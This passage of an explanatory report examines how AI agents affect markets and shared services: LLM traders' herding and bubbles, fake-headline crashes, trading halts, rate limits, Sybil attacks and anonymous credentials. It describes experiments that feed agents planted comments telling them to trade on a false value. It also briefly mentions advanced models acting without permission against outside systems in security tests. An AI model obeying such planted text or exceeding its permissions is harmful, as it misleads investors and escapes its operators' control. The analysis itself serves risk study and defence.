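Field evidence comes mostly from older software. The economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations that adopted it raised their profit margins only if they had competitors nearby. Where there were just two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did, according to an early version of the study. We would expect this pattern if the software weakened competition. But the economists had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

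Fish and colleagues cite a study by Adams and others, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but this evidence is weaker because such firms may differ from others in many ways. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarises the arguments in favour of pricing algorithms. Landlords who use them adjust rents more quickly to market conditions, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts also tempt members of a cartel to undercut it when they expect high demand.

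Companies are now using language models for pricing too. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. This does not establish that their prices are too high.

### Language models as traders

By September 2026, customers of the US broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Whether such agents would make a market less stable depends partly on whether they herd, that is, copy other traders instead of relying on their own information.

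In one experiment, language models herded less than finance professionals. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes how researchers gave the models a test designed for the professionals. Each trader has a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models followed their own clue 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. Information cascades, in which traders ignore their own clue because of what others have done, appeared in up to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

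When researchers gave the models explicit guidance on maximising profit, as a trading firm probably would, the models began to join profitable cascades, though they still passed up most of them. They also joined more unprofitable ones.

Studies of price bubbles disagree about how language models trade. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that they usually traded near an asset's true value, whether all the traders ran on one model or several models competed. Their portfolios were also more similar than those of human traders. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found a much wider range of behaviour.

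In their market, six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds. The price in each round is

p = (average forecast + 3)/1.05,

where 3 is the expected dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, which is the asset's true value, the price is 60. But if everyone forecasts 120, the price is about 117, so a shared mistake looks almost correct.

Some models kept the price near 60, while others produced bubbles in which it rose above 300. When different models traded together, the same mixture could stay calm in one run and produce repeated bubbles in the next, even if most of the models did not form bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. Advanced models that valued the asset correctly among their own copies began to follow the trend when other agents did. This could earn them more, but it could also make prices swing further. Testing each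 model only among its own copies would have missed this change.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether different models make similar trades. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Overall, the correlation was strong enough that averaging over any number of models could remove at most about half of the remaining variance, consistent with the variance formula for large groups.

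Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. But seven models make only 21 pairs, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Research on models' errors in other tasks is divided on this question.

Similar behaviour isn't always harmful, because traders who respond alike to correct information help the price to adjust. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which the asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the value more closely as the share of traders that were language models increased.

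The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's information in every round, each claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high. In markets with only language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level in markets with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

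The test was severe because every agent read the same false story for the whole simulation, along with instructions in the comments to trade on the lower value, and no source contradicted them. Each market used only one language model, so the experiment shows the danger of shared information but doesn't test whether mixing models would help.

Wang and Saxena's simulation did include mixtures of models. They first showed a fake headline to three models from different companies, and all three sold everything they held. The models did the same when shown the fake press release that fooled human investors in 2000 and cost the US company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made the same decisions, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Mixing the models barely helped, as expected when all of them sell on the same news.

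The agents could also do harm without a hoax. When 400 agents used a model that sold as prices fell, a crash about the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Each agent was only reducing its own losses, like the banks at their leverage cap.

Mixing models should help when they would respond differently to the same event. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* argues that different models are not enough, because the agents also have to interact in independent environments. That is difficult to arrange in a market, where everyone sees the same price. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) suggests that regulators could add stabilising instructions to the agents' prompts. This might calm the market, but any flaw in the instructions would affect every agent.

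### What financial authorities say

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks that cross borders, addressed AI several times in 2026. In June it called on financial institutions to build safeguards (PYMNTS, *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board*, 2026). At the end of August its chair warned the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly fall and that frontier AI brought further risks (Bailey, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, 2026).

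The letter's most urgent warning about AI concerned hacking. According to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026), Bailey asked financial firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once or hits technology they share. In October the FSB published 12 sound practices for adopting AI, as Lai (2026) reported in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*. The same month, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) listed AI among the risks the FSB had highlighted, alongside private credit and volatile government bonds.

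The warning about hacking followed incidents in which advanced models acted without permission against outside systems during security tests. Those incidents did not happen in financial markets, so the idea that similar actions could cause a financial crisis is an inference.

There is less direct evidence for a crash caused by trading agents. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. But the programs of 2010 were far simpler than today's agents, and the experiments with language models took place in simulated markets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* acknowledges that one of its theorems about herding depends on a parameter rising under market stress, and that no experiment has tested whether it does.

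### Trading halts

Unlike a cap on one trader's position or a broker's check on one customer's orders, a trading halt applies to everyone in a market, so it works without anyone knowing which traders are agents or who runs them. During the five-second pause in 2010, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction. Buyers had time to notice the low price, and the selling program could not add to the fall. The timing of the recovery suggests that the pause helped, but nobody can know what would have happened without it.

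US exchanges have since added a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down, which keeps trades in each share within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, normally 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A separate rule stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

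The market-wide rule halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed trading and done no harm. The group included the exchanges that run the halts, and it had no similar panic without halts to compare them with.

Pauses in individual shares worked less well on August 24, 2015, when US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders can't easily tell what a fund is worth while some of the shares it holds aren't trading, so halting those shares can drive away buyers of the fund.

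A trading halt can also come too late. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, the halt for large shares didn't begin in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. Each agent sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Controls built into the agents worked better. One froze an agent's orders without waiting for its language model to respond, and another set a hard limit on losses outside the model. Together they removed the crash after the headline and the extra fall caused by agents selling as prices dropped.

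Such controls protect a market only if enough operators install them. Their design also matters, because a loss limit that works by selling can speed up a fall in prices, as a leverage cap does.

Economists also worry that the prospect of a halt may make investors trade earlier. Suppose trading will stop when the market is down 5%, and it is now down 4%. An investor who needs to sell today may be unable to once trading stops, so it is safer to sell now. If many investors reason this way, their selling pushes the decline to 5% and causes the halt they feared. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this in a theoretical model in 1994, and others have called it the magnet effect. AI agents that all know the rule and watch the price continuously could reach the same conclusion within seconds of one another.

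The best-known example is from China in January 2016, when a new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. The market hit both limits on the rule's first day. Three days later it hit both again after only about 15 minutes of trading, and the regulator suspended the rule that night. The two limits were unusually close together, so investors had good reason to rush to sell once trading resumed. But they were also worried about the currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the rule may not have been the main cause of the falls.

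### Capital buffers that change with the cycle

A buffer can prevent forced selling. Crockett argued that risk builds up in good times, when prices are high and lending grows quickly, and leads to losses in the recession. Banks should therefore build up buffers in good times and draw on them in bad ones. Borio calls this the time dimension of macro-prudential regulation. The other dimension is how risk is spread across the system, and it gives regulators a reason to set stricter standards for banks whose failure would do more damage.

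Suppose the regulator in the leverage example limits banks' assets to 8 times their equity in good times, and raises the limit to 10 when prices start to fall. A bank with 100 of assets then begins with 12.5 of equity. After a loss of 1, it has 99 of assets and 11.5 of equity. That is a ratio of 8.6, so it doesn't have to sell anything. Its assets can fall almost 2.8% from their starting value before it reaches the limit of 10. But if the regulator doesn't raise the limit in time, the bank has to sell 7 after the first loss of 1, nearly as much as in the original example.

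Since 2010, international banking standards have included a buffer of this kind, which national regulators can raise and lower. The best evidence comes from an earlier Spanish scheme, which from 2000 required banks to set aside more money for loan losses in good times. Jiménez, Ongena, Peydró and Saurina compared banks that the scheme affected to different degrees. They found that it smoothed the supply of credit and helped firms keep their financing during the crisis that began in 2008. The reserves were still much too small for the losses that followed, and Spain needed European help to rescue several banks.

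Capital rules also cover only some institutions. An investor whose agent trades without borrowed money has no leverage cap to meet, but the agent may still sell everything after one headline. A larger capital buffer at a bank would not stop that sale, though it could keep the bank from having to sell too.

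## Why do limits per account fail when one party runs many agents?

If each account may send 60 requests a minute, someone who opens ten accounts can send 600, because every account gets the same fixed amount. By contrast, a bank whose assets are capped at ten times its equity gains nothing by splitting into ten smaller banks, because each new bank has a tenth of the equity and may hold only a tenth of the assets.

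### How a token bucket works

Online services commonly enforce rate limits with a token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds up to b tokens. The service adds r tokens a second until the bucket is full, and removes one for each request it accepts. When the bucket is empty, the service rejects requests until new tokens arrive. Anthropic's API, which other programs use to access its models, works this way, according to the company's *Rate limits*.

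The refill rate sets the long-run average request rate, and the bucket size sets the largest burst. Amazon Web Services' *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* gives the example of a 100-token bucket, which allows 100 requests of one kind in one second.

Suppose the website's owner enforces the limit of 60 requests a minute with a bucket that holds 60 tokens and refills at one token a second. For an agent that starts with a full bucket, a minute might go as follows.

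| Time | Tokens available | Requests sent | Requests accepted | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 20 seconds | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 seconds | 35 | 40 | 35 | 0 |

The site accepted 120 requests within 60 seconds, twice the nominal limit, because the agent began with a full bucket. If a bucket holds b tokens and refills at r tokens per second, the service accepts at most b + rt requests from one account in t seconds. With a bucket that held only one token, the agent could make at most 61 successful requests in the same 60 seconds. Anthropic warns its customers that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

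For a party with n accounts, the bound becomes n(b + rt). With 1,000 accounts and full buckets of 60, the party can send 60,000 requests at once and another 1,000 every second after that, while the website's servers can answer only 100 a second. Smaller buckets would prevent the initial burst but not the 1,000 requests a second that follow.

The owner could instead use one bucket for the whole site and refill it at 100 tokens a second. That would protect the servers no matter how many accounts anyone had, but it wouldn't share the capacity fairly. A party that ran 900 of 1,000 equally busy agents would get about 90% of the answers.

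Rejected requests can also cause trouble if the agents all retry at once. OpenAI advises customers to wait at least as long as its servers specify, and to add a small random delay so that their programs don't all retry at the same moment.

### What AI providers count

A rate limit applies separately to each unit the service counts, such as a network address or an account, so limiting each address would not have stopped the crawlers that hit SourceHut. Under IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, a single home connection usually has 2^64 addresses, so a limit on each one has little effect. Limits on API keys, the passwords that programs use, have the same weakness if a customer can create more keys.

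AI providers therefore count usage at a higher level. Anthropic sets its limits for each organisation. A customer can set lower limits for its workspaces, but the organisation's limit still applies even if those add up to more. OpenAI counts by organisation and project, not by user. Google's *Rate limits* apply to each project, not each API key, and Mistral's *Usage limits* include rate limits for each workspace. AWS counts by account and region for its container service.

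A customer that runs 1,000 agents in one Anthropic organisation has one combined limit for each class of model, however many keys the agents use. But that limit no longer caps the customer's total use if the customer registers a second organisation.

Providers make new accounts less useful by giving them lower limits at first. Anthropic may give new organisations lower limits until they have built up a history, and describes this as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. It also limits how fast an organisation's use can grow from one minute to the next. Google's highest tier requires $1,000 in payments and 30 days since the first payment.

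How much a customer gains from a second registration depends on which limit matters most to them. For the model Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 500,000 input tokens (pieces of text) a minute and the highest allows 4 million, so eight organisations on the lowest tier could together match one on the highest. But the lowest tier caps monthly spending at $500 and the highest at $200,000, so matching the higher spending cap would take 400 organisations.

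### Fairness between internet connections

Network engineers faced the same problem when dividing the capacity of internet lines. Most internet traffic at the time used TCP, a set of rules for sending data in small packets. When a line is overloaded, network equipment drops some packets. Each TCP sender then cuts its speed, typically by half, and gradually speeds up again. Connections that share a congested line under similar conditions end up with about the same speed.

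Suppose ten households share a line that carries 100 megabits a second, split equally among open connections. With one connection each, every household gets 10 megabits. If one household opens 11 connections, the line has 20 in total and each connection gets 5 megabits. That household gets 55 megabits and the others get 5 each, although no connection has more than its equal share.

*Flow Rate Fairness* (Briscoe, 2007) compared judging fairness by each connection's rate to calling food rations fair because all the boxes are the same size, however many boxes each person gets. Users could gain by opening more connections and keeping them open longer, and file-sharing programs were doing both. Users could also gain by cooperating. If three pairs of computers relay data for one another, their three connections become nine on the shared line, and a fourth pair that doesn't take part gets a third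 as much as each of the others.

Briscoe proposed measuring how much congestion each user causes, roughly the amount of the user's data that the network has to drop. Like Pigou's charge, this measure reflects the harm to others. If a line is dropping 1% of its traffic, a user who sends 10 gigabytes over it accounts for 100 megabytes of dropped data, whether they use one connection or a thousand. Sending the same data at night, when the line has spare capacity, adds nothing to the user's total.

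Someone still has to add up each user's total. Briscoe argued that internet providers could do this where their customers connect, because they already know those customers and bill them. A provider could keep its flat monthly fee and limit how much congestion it covers. But this works only between parties that exist outside the network, such as people and companies. Briscoe wrote that fairness between connections is meaningless if a party can define itself as any number of connections.

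Floyd and Allman (2008) took a more relaxed view in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic*. They considered rough equality between connections good enough for ordinary traffic, because it requires little of network equipment or of contracts between providers. They knew that users could exploit it and that engineers disagreed about what to count, but they were not aware of any reports that severe congestion or intolerable unfairness dominated the internet. They also doubted that people wanted a network where you get what you pay for, since users with more money could crowd out the rest.

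The evidence shows that a limit with an obvious loophole can work for decades if most people don't use the loophole. Most traffic came from standard software that slowed down when the network was busy. The web browsing standard at the time also called for programs to keep no more than two lasting connections to a server. AI agents depend less on such software because they can write their own, as Anthropic's agents did when they asked for a slot 30 times a second.

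### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies wanted the answers for distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms did not allow these three to distil Claude.

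The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Anthropic did not publish figures for individual accounts or say how long each was active, so it's unclear how many accounts would have looked ordinary. The volume per account probably varied a lot. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each.

A stricter cap would have done little. If Anthropic had limited each account to 100 exchanges in total, 24,000 accounts could still have collected 2.4 million exchanges, and many honest customers would have used up their allowance within days.

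The pattern was much clearer across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which seems harmless if one customer sends it. Variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic.

Much of the access came through resellers. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

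Escaping volume limits may not have been the main purpose. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies could not have become large customers instead. Spreading the traffic across accounts also made it harder to detect, and no single ban could stop it.

The case shows that a limit on each account gives little information about the party behind thousands of them. It isn't an example of permitted actions adding up to harm, because these accounts broke Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions even if each one's volume was ordinary. The description of events also comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and used the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports, though the arithmetic would be the same whoever held the accounts.

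In response, Anthropic built tools that look for coordinated activity across accounts and shared what it found with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most.

### Douceur's result

Anthropic could find these links because it sees every account and its payment details. In *The Sybil Attack*, the 2002 Microsoft Research paper that gave the attack its name, Douceur considered what participants can establish without such an authority.

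In Douceur's model, computers can identify one another only through messages. An honest computer presents one identity, but a dishonest one may present several. The model's other assumptions favor the honest computers. Every message arrives, encryption works, and nobody can block the network by flooding it. If honest computers can't tell whether two identities belong to different computers even under these conditions, they will do no better on a real network.

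Two strangers can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. For example, each might have to solve a puzzle within ten seconds. Douceur proved that such tests have four weaknesses:

- Participants have unequal resources. A computer 1,000 times as powerful as the weakest one that the test must admit can pass as 1,000 computers.
- Tests at different times don't prove anything. A machine that solves one ten-second puzzle after another can create 8,640 identities a day.
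- Members can vouch for impostors. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, an attacker with ten identities can admit as many more as it likes.
- Members who test newcomers at different times can't rely on one another's results. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, even the weakest attacker can present 100 identities, by passing the tests of a different ten members each time.

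The tests therefore work only if all participants have nearly equal resources and are all tested at the same time. If members vouch for newcomers, the number of members required to vouch for each newcomer must also be greater than the number of dishonest participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large system. Nearly equal resources are even less realistic now that anyone can rent a thousand cloud machines for an hour.

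The result doesn't rule out an authority that checks who people are, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no way to make sure each party gets only one identity. The survey adds that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which may be slow and expensive. Researchers have since proposed credentials that would confirm the holder is a distinct person without revealing which one.

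Systems can also depend on an authority without their designers giving it much thought. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified its members partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organizations that assign them. A planned IPv6 privacy feature, unrelated to storage, would have weakened the protection this gave.

### When a second name pays

A designer can try to make extra names useless instead of preventing people from using them. The computer scientists Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara studied this for online auctions. They called an auction false-name-proof if nobody can gain by bidding under more than one name.

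Suppose a data centre auctions two time slots on a server. A research group would pay 8 for both slots but has no use for just one. A trader would pay 5 for either slot and 10 for both. The data centre uses a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which gives the slots to the bids with the highest total and charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. Economists like this design because a bidder using only one name can never gain by lying about how much it values the slots.

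If the trader bids honestly under one name, it wins both slots and pays 8, the amount the research group loses, which leaves the trader a gain of 2.

But the trader could send two agents that each bid 5 for a different slot. Without the first agent, the research group would win, and the outcome for everyone else would be worth 8. With the first agent, the others get only the second agent's 5, so the first agent pays the difference of 3. The second agent also pays 3, by the same reasoning. The trader gets both slots for 6 instead of 8.

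The trader can do even better if each agent bids 8. The other bidders then get 8 whether or not the first agent takes part, so the first agent pays nothing, and the second pays nothing for the same reason. A trader who valued the slots at only 1 each could win both for free, and the research group would get neither.

Yokoo and colleagues proved in 2004 that no auction of several items can both be false-name-proof and always give the items to the bidders who value them most, if nobody has to pay more than they bid. The data centre in the example could make a second name useless by selling both slots as a single lot and charging the winner the second-highest bid. But two small users who each wanted one slot and would pay 6 for it would then lose to the research group's bid of 8, although together they value the slots at 12.

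Votes are even harder to protect. In a majority vote, each extra name is an extra vote. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer showed in 2008 that, with two options and no built-in preference between them, the best voting rule that is immune to extra names picks an option if all the voters agree on it, and otherwise tosses a coin.

### Puzzles against spam

Another approach is to require a scarce resource, such as computing time, for each identity or message. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer solve a small puzzle for every email. A few seconds of computing for one email is hardly noticeable, but someone who sends millions needs a great deal of computing time.

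Douceur describes a puzzle of this kind as a possible test of identity. The challenger sends a random number, and the other computer has to find values that, combined with that number and put through a scrambling function, give a result ending in n binary zeros. It can only find them by trial and error, so each additional zero doubles the average work, while checking the answer always takes a single step.

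In their 2004 paper *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued against using computational puzzles to limit spam. They calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard to hold back spammers who use hijacked computers, and got similar answers. But records from a large internet provider showed that puzzles that hard would also prevent a significant number of legitimate senders from sending their usual mail.

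If a computer must spend ten seconds solving a puzzle for each message, for example, it can send 8,640 messages a day. A charity with one mail server would need more than 11 days to send its newsletter to 100,000 subscribers, while a spammer with 10,000 hijacked computers could send 86 million messages a day.

Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in 2006 that puzzles could work if senders with a good reputation got easier ones. That would help the charity, but it requires identities that last, because a sender with a bad record can otherwise return under a new identifier, as Briscoe pointed out about connections.

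Puzzles would do even less against AI agents. If a processor core costs 4 cents an hour to rent, a ten-second puzzle costs about a hundredth of a cent, and 10,000 of them cost just over a dollar. Running the agent's model may well cost more than that. Such puzzles would noticeably delay people with old phones while adding little to a fleet operator's bill.

### What it costs to keep many identities going

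A one-off cost and a recurring one can have very different effects. In *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) define C(s, T) as the minimum cost of keeping the influence of s independent participants for T periods. On a website, influence would be the share of requests that the site answers. They ask whether this cost is proportional to s × T, in which case keeping a thousand identities for a year would cost 365 times as much as keeping them for a day.

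Their first theorem covers resources with four properties. The holder can divide the resource among identities, move it from one identity to another, and use it again in the next period. Influence must also depend only on the total, however the holder divides it. If an identity needs at least r units of such a resource, then

C(s, T) ≤ s × r + h(s, T),

where h is the cost of coordinating the identities. The first term doesn't contain T, because the holder buys the resource once and keeps it. The theorem assumes that h also grows more slowly than s × T. The total cost then does too.

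The second theorem concerns resources that each identity must supply through a channel of its own. The channel has a maximum rate, nobody can credit its output to another identity, and nothing carries over to the next period. In this case,

C(s, T) ≥ s × T × r.

Suppose a website asks for a refundable deposit of $10 per account. A party with 1,000 accounts has to put up $10,000, whether it keeps them for a day or ten years. If the site instead requires a daily task that takes 10 cents' worth of a person's time, the same accounts cost $36,500 a year, or $365,000 over ten years. The party saves with the deposit only by reusing it over time, because the thousandth account requires the same $10 as the first.

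The deposit costs slightly more than the theorem implies, because the model includes only new spending. At an interest rate of 5%, locking up $10,000 costs $500 a year in lost interest, and that loss grows with both the number of accounts and time. The sharp division between the two kinds of resource therefore applies only to money spent, not to the full economic cost.

The first theorem also excludes rules under which influence doesn't simply add up, such as one that gives each identity influence equal to the square root of what it holds. Such rules are meant to restrain large holders, but they can reward splitting if names are free. A holder of 100 units has an influence of 10 under one name, but 100 if it splits the units evenly among 100 names.

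Maleki and colleagues use Bitcoin and Ethereum as examples. Bitcoin miners can reuse their hardware and pool it, and an earlier study found that the four largest pools routinely controlled more than half of the network's computing power. In 2023, the staking service Lido controlled about 30% of the money staked on Ethereum. These figures fit the theory but don't test it, because pools and staking services may have grown large for other reasons.

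The second theorem nearly restates its definitions, which already require each identity to use up something new in every period. Finding a real resource that meets those definitions is much harder. Maleki and colleagues suggest secure chips that tie activity to one device, and tasks that need a person's attention in real time. They acknowledge that people can rent out devices, sell credentials and automate tasks meant for humans. AI agents make that automation easier, so a daily task may soon no longer require a person.

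Where such a resource exists, extra names don't increase an attacker's share. In one of the paper's illustrations, an attacker with m channels faces 200 honest participants and gets a share of m/(m + 200). With 50 channels, the share is 20%, whether the attacker uses 400 names or 1,000.

Maleki and colleagues put account limits in this second class only if each account is bound to a channel that its holder can't transfer. Otherwise someone can get around the limit by creating more accounts. An account's history is a reusable resource too, because a party that has paid Google $1,000 and waited 30 days doesn't have to do so again next month. If people can sell such accounts, the history is also transferable. Such requirements slow down someone assembling thousands of accounts but add little to the cost of keeping them.

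A fee for each request falls outside both theorems, because anyone can pay it for someone else but can't spend the same money twice. Like the charge for delay, the total fee stays the same however many names the sender uses. Briscoe saw this advantage in counting dropped data instead of connections.

### Are copies of one agent independent?

A Sybil attack normally involves deception, but an operator that openly runs 1,000 copies of an agent deceives nobody. Whether a service should count the copies as one participant or 1,000 depends on the purpose of the count.

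If a limit is meant to share capacity, the service should count requests and attribute them to the operator who controls the agents. An operator can usually choose whether one agent sends 1,000 requests or 1,000 agents send one each, so the number of agents is as poor a basis for dividing capacity as the number of connections was in Briscoe's account of the internet. But if 1,000 strangers each run a copy of the same agent for their own purposes, each has a separate claim to a share.

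Votes and double checks need agents whose errors are independent, even when separate parties run them. Douceur was concerned with systems that give the same job to several computers so that one bad computer can't spoil the result. Suppose a company sends a contract to five agents for review, and five honest firms run them on the same model. A perfect identity check would confirm that the firms are separate, but all five agents might still overlook the same clause. If copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 copies are worth only about two independent reviewers under the formula for correlated judges.

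One operator could also run several different models whose errors are less alike. That would help against honest mistakes but not against a dishonest operator, who could alter all the answers. The company that sent the contract would need to know who runs the agents, which identity checks can help establish, and how often their models fail together, which only testing the models can establish.

It isn't always obvious who controls an agent. Suppose a million people ask an assistant hosted by one company to look something up on the same website. If the website counts the company as one visitor, a million people have to share a single allowance of 60 requests a minute. If it counts each user separately, its operator has to take the company's word that the users exist, and a dishonest company could invent any number of them. Briscoe described a similar difficulty with internet addresses, because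 hundreds of accounts may share one.

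## Can a limit follow the party behind the agents without identifying it?

A website can hold one party to one limit only if it can recognise that a thousand requests come from that party. The simplest way is to make every visitor log in under a verified name. But the site's owner would then have a record of what each person reads, and owners who compared their records could follow people from site to site.

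Many people already try to prevent this, for example by using a VPN, a service that hides their internet address. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, points out that hiding also makes them look more like bots. Sites respond with block pages and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop programs), or ask for an email address. AI agents make the problem worse because many run on the same software in the same data centres, which makes it hard to tell one user's agents from another's.

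In principle, a site's owner needs to know only whether the party behind a request is still within its limit. An anonymous credential is a cryptographic token that proves this without revealing who holds it. Because it limits each party and not the total, a large enough crowd could still overload the site. But if extra credentials are hard to get, the owner can at least divide capacity among parties instead of accounts.

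### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is a method of signing automated requests. An agent platform's operator publishes a key, its agents sign each request with a matching secret key, and any site can check the signature.

The signature identifies the platform but not its user. Suppose one customer of a popular assistant sends 50 agents to flood a pizzeria's website. The agents' requests carry the same signature as those from customers who want a pizza. As Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out, blocking the platform would block the honest customers too. Cloudflare doesn't want to extend the signatures to individual users, because sites could then track those users.

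A company that runs its own fleet doesn't have this problem, because the operator named in the signature is also the party the site wants to limit.

### How Privacy Pass works

Privacy Pass separates the party that knows the user from the site that enforces the limit. Its developers created it in 2018 to spare users of Tor, a network that hides internet addresses, from constant CAPTCHAs. To limit agents, an AI platform could let each logged-in user collect, say, 100 tokens an hour from an issuer. A token then works as follows:

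1. The user's software picks a long random number, called a nullifier, and disguises it.
2. The issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and its signature are the token.
4. The software sends the token with a request. The site checks the signature and makes sure that it has not seen the number before.

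A small example shows how the disguise works. All the arithmetic is modulo 33, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 33 is kept. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which should give the original number.

Suppose the nullifier is 5. The software picks another random number, 2, and computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7 when divided by 33. It sends the 7 to the issuer. The issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves 28, and sends that back. The software divides 28 by 2 and gets 14. This is a valid signature on 5, because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, while the site sees only 5 and 14. Other nullifiers would also have produced 7 with a different random number, so the issuer can't work out which one it signed. The real system uses numbers more than 600 digits long.

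The site can't tell whether 100 tokens came from one user or from 100 different users, according to a presentation of Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials to the IETF, which sets many internet standards. The limit therefore depends entirely on how many tokens each user can collect. Cloudflare argues that an AI platform has a reason to be strict, because an issuer could stop trusting a platform that let its users have too many.

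Cloudflare lists three shortcomings of Privacy Pass for limiting agents. The first is the amount of data needed to issue tokens. With the most widely used type, the user and issuer exchange about half a kilobyte per token, or 500 kilobytes for 1,000 requests.

Privacy Pass also can't easily set a separate limit for each site. If the software used the same token at two sites, their owners could compare the numbers and see that they had the same visitor. A user with 100 tokens can therefore safely make 100 requests across all sites, not 100 at each site.

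Finally, nobody can cancel one user's tokens. A site that detects an attack can refuse the request, but the attacker can still spend their remaining tokens.

### Credentials for more than one use

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) address the first two shortcomings. The issuer signs one credential, and the user's software derives up to N single-use tokens from it without contacting the issuer again. Sites can't link these tokens to one another. The software can make N requests at each site that accepts the credential, and it can send them all at once. ARC has no way to cancel a credential, so an attacker can always make all N requests.

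The IETF's Privacy Pass working group abandoned ARC on July 22, 2026, according to the history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). The group had found no attractive version that would prevent a quantum computer from linking a credential's uses. Someone could record requests today and identify the users once such computers exist.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card with a hidden balance. To spend credits, the software reveals the token's nullifier and proves that the balance is large enough without revealing it. The issuer checks that the nullifier is new and returns a fresh token for the remaining credits. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes the unlinkability as information-theoretic, meaning that no amount of computing power can break it.

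The user's software sends a token with each request and gets a new one back, so a site can respond to what the user does. It can deduct more credits for a request that takes more work, so a search that takes the server as much work as fifty pages could use fifty credits. It can also cut off an attacker by not returning a token. But the software can't make its next request until it has the new token, so one token can't support several requests at the same time.

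Neither scheme is cheaper overall than the best version of Privacy Pass. Cloudflare's measurements imply these totals for 1,000 requests, including the cost of issuing the tokens:

| Scheme | Server's computing time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass, most widely used type | 2.7 seconds | 0.8 MB |
| Privacy Pass, faster type | 0.16 seconds | 0.16 MB |
| ARC | 0.74 seconds | 0.29 MB |
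| ACT | 1.8 seconds | 2.0 MB |

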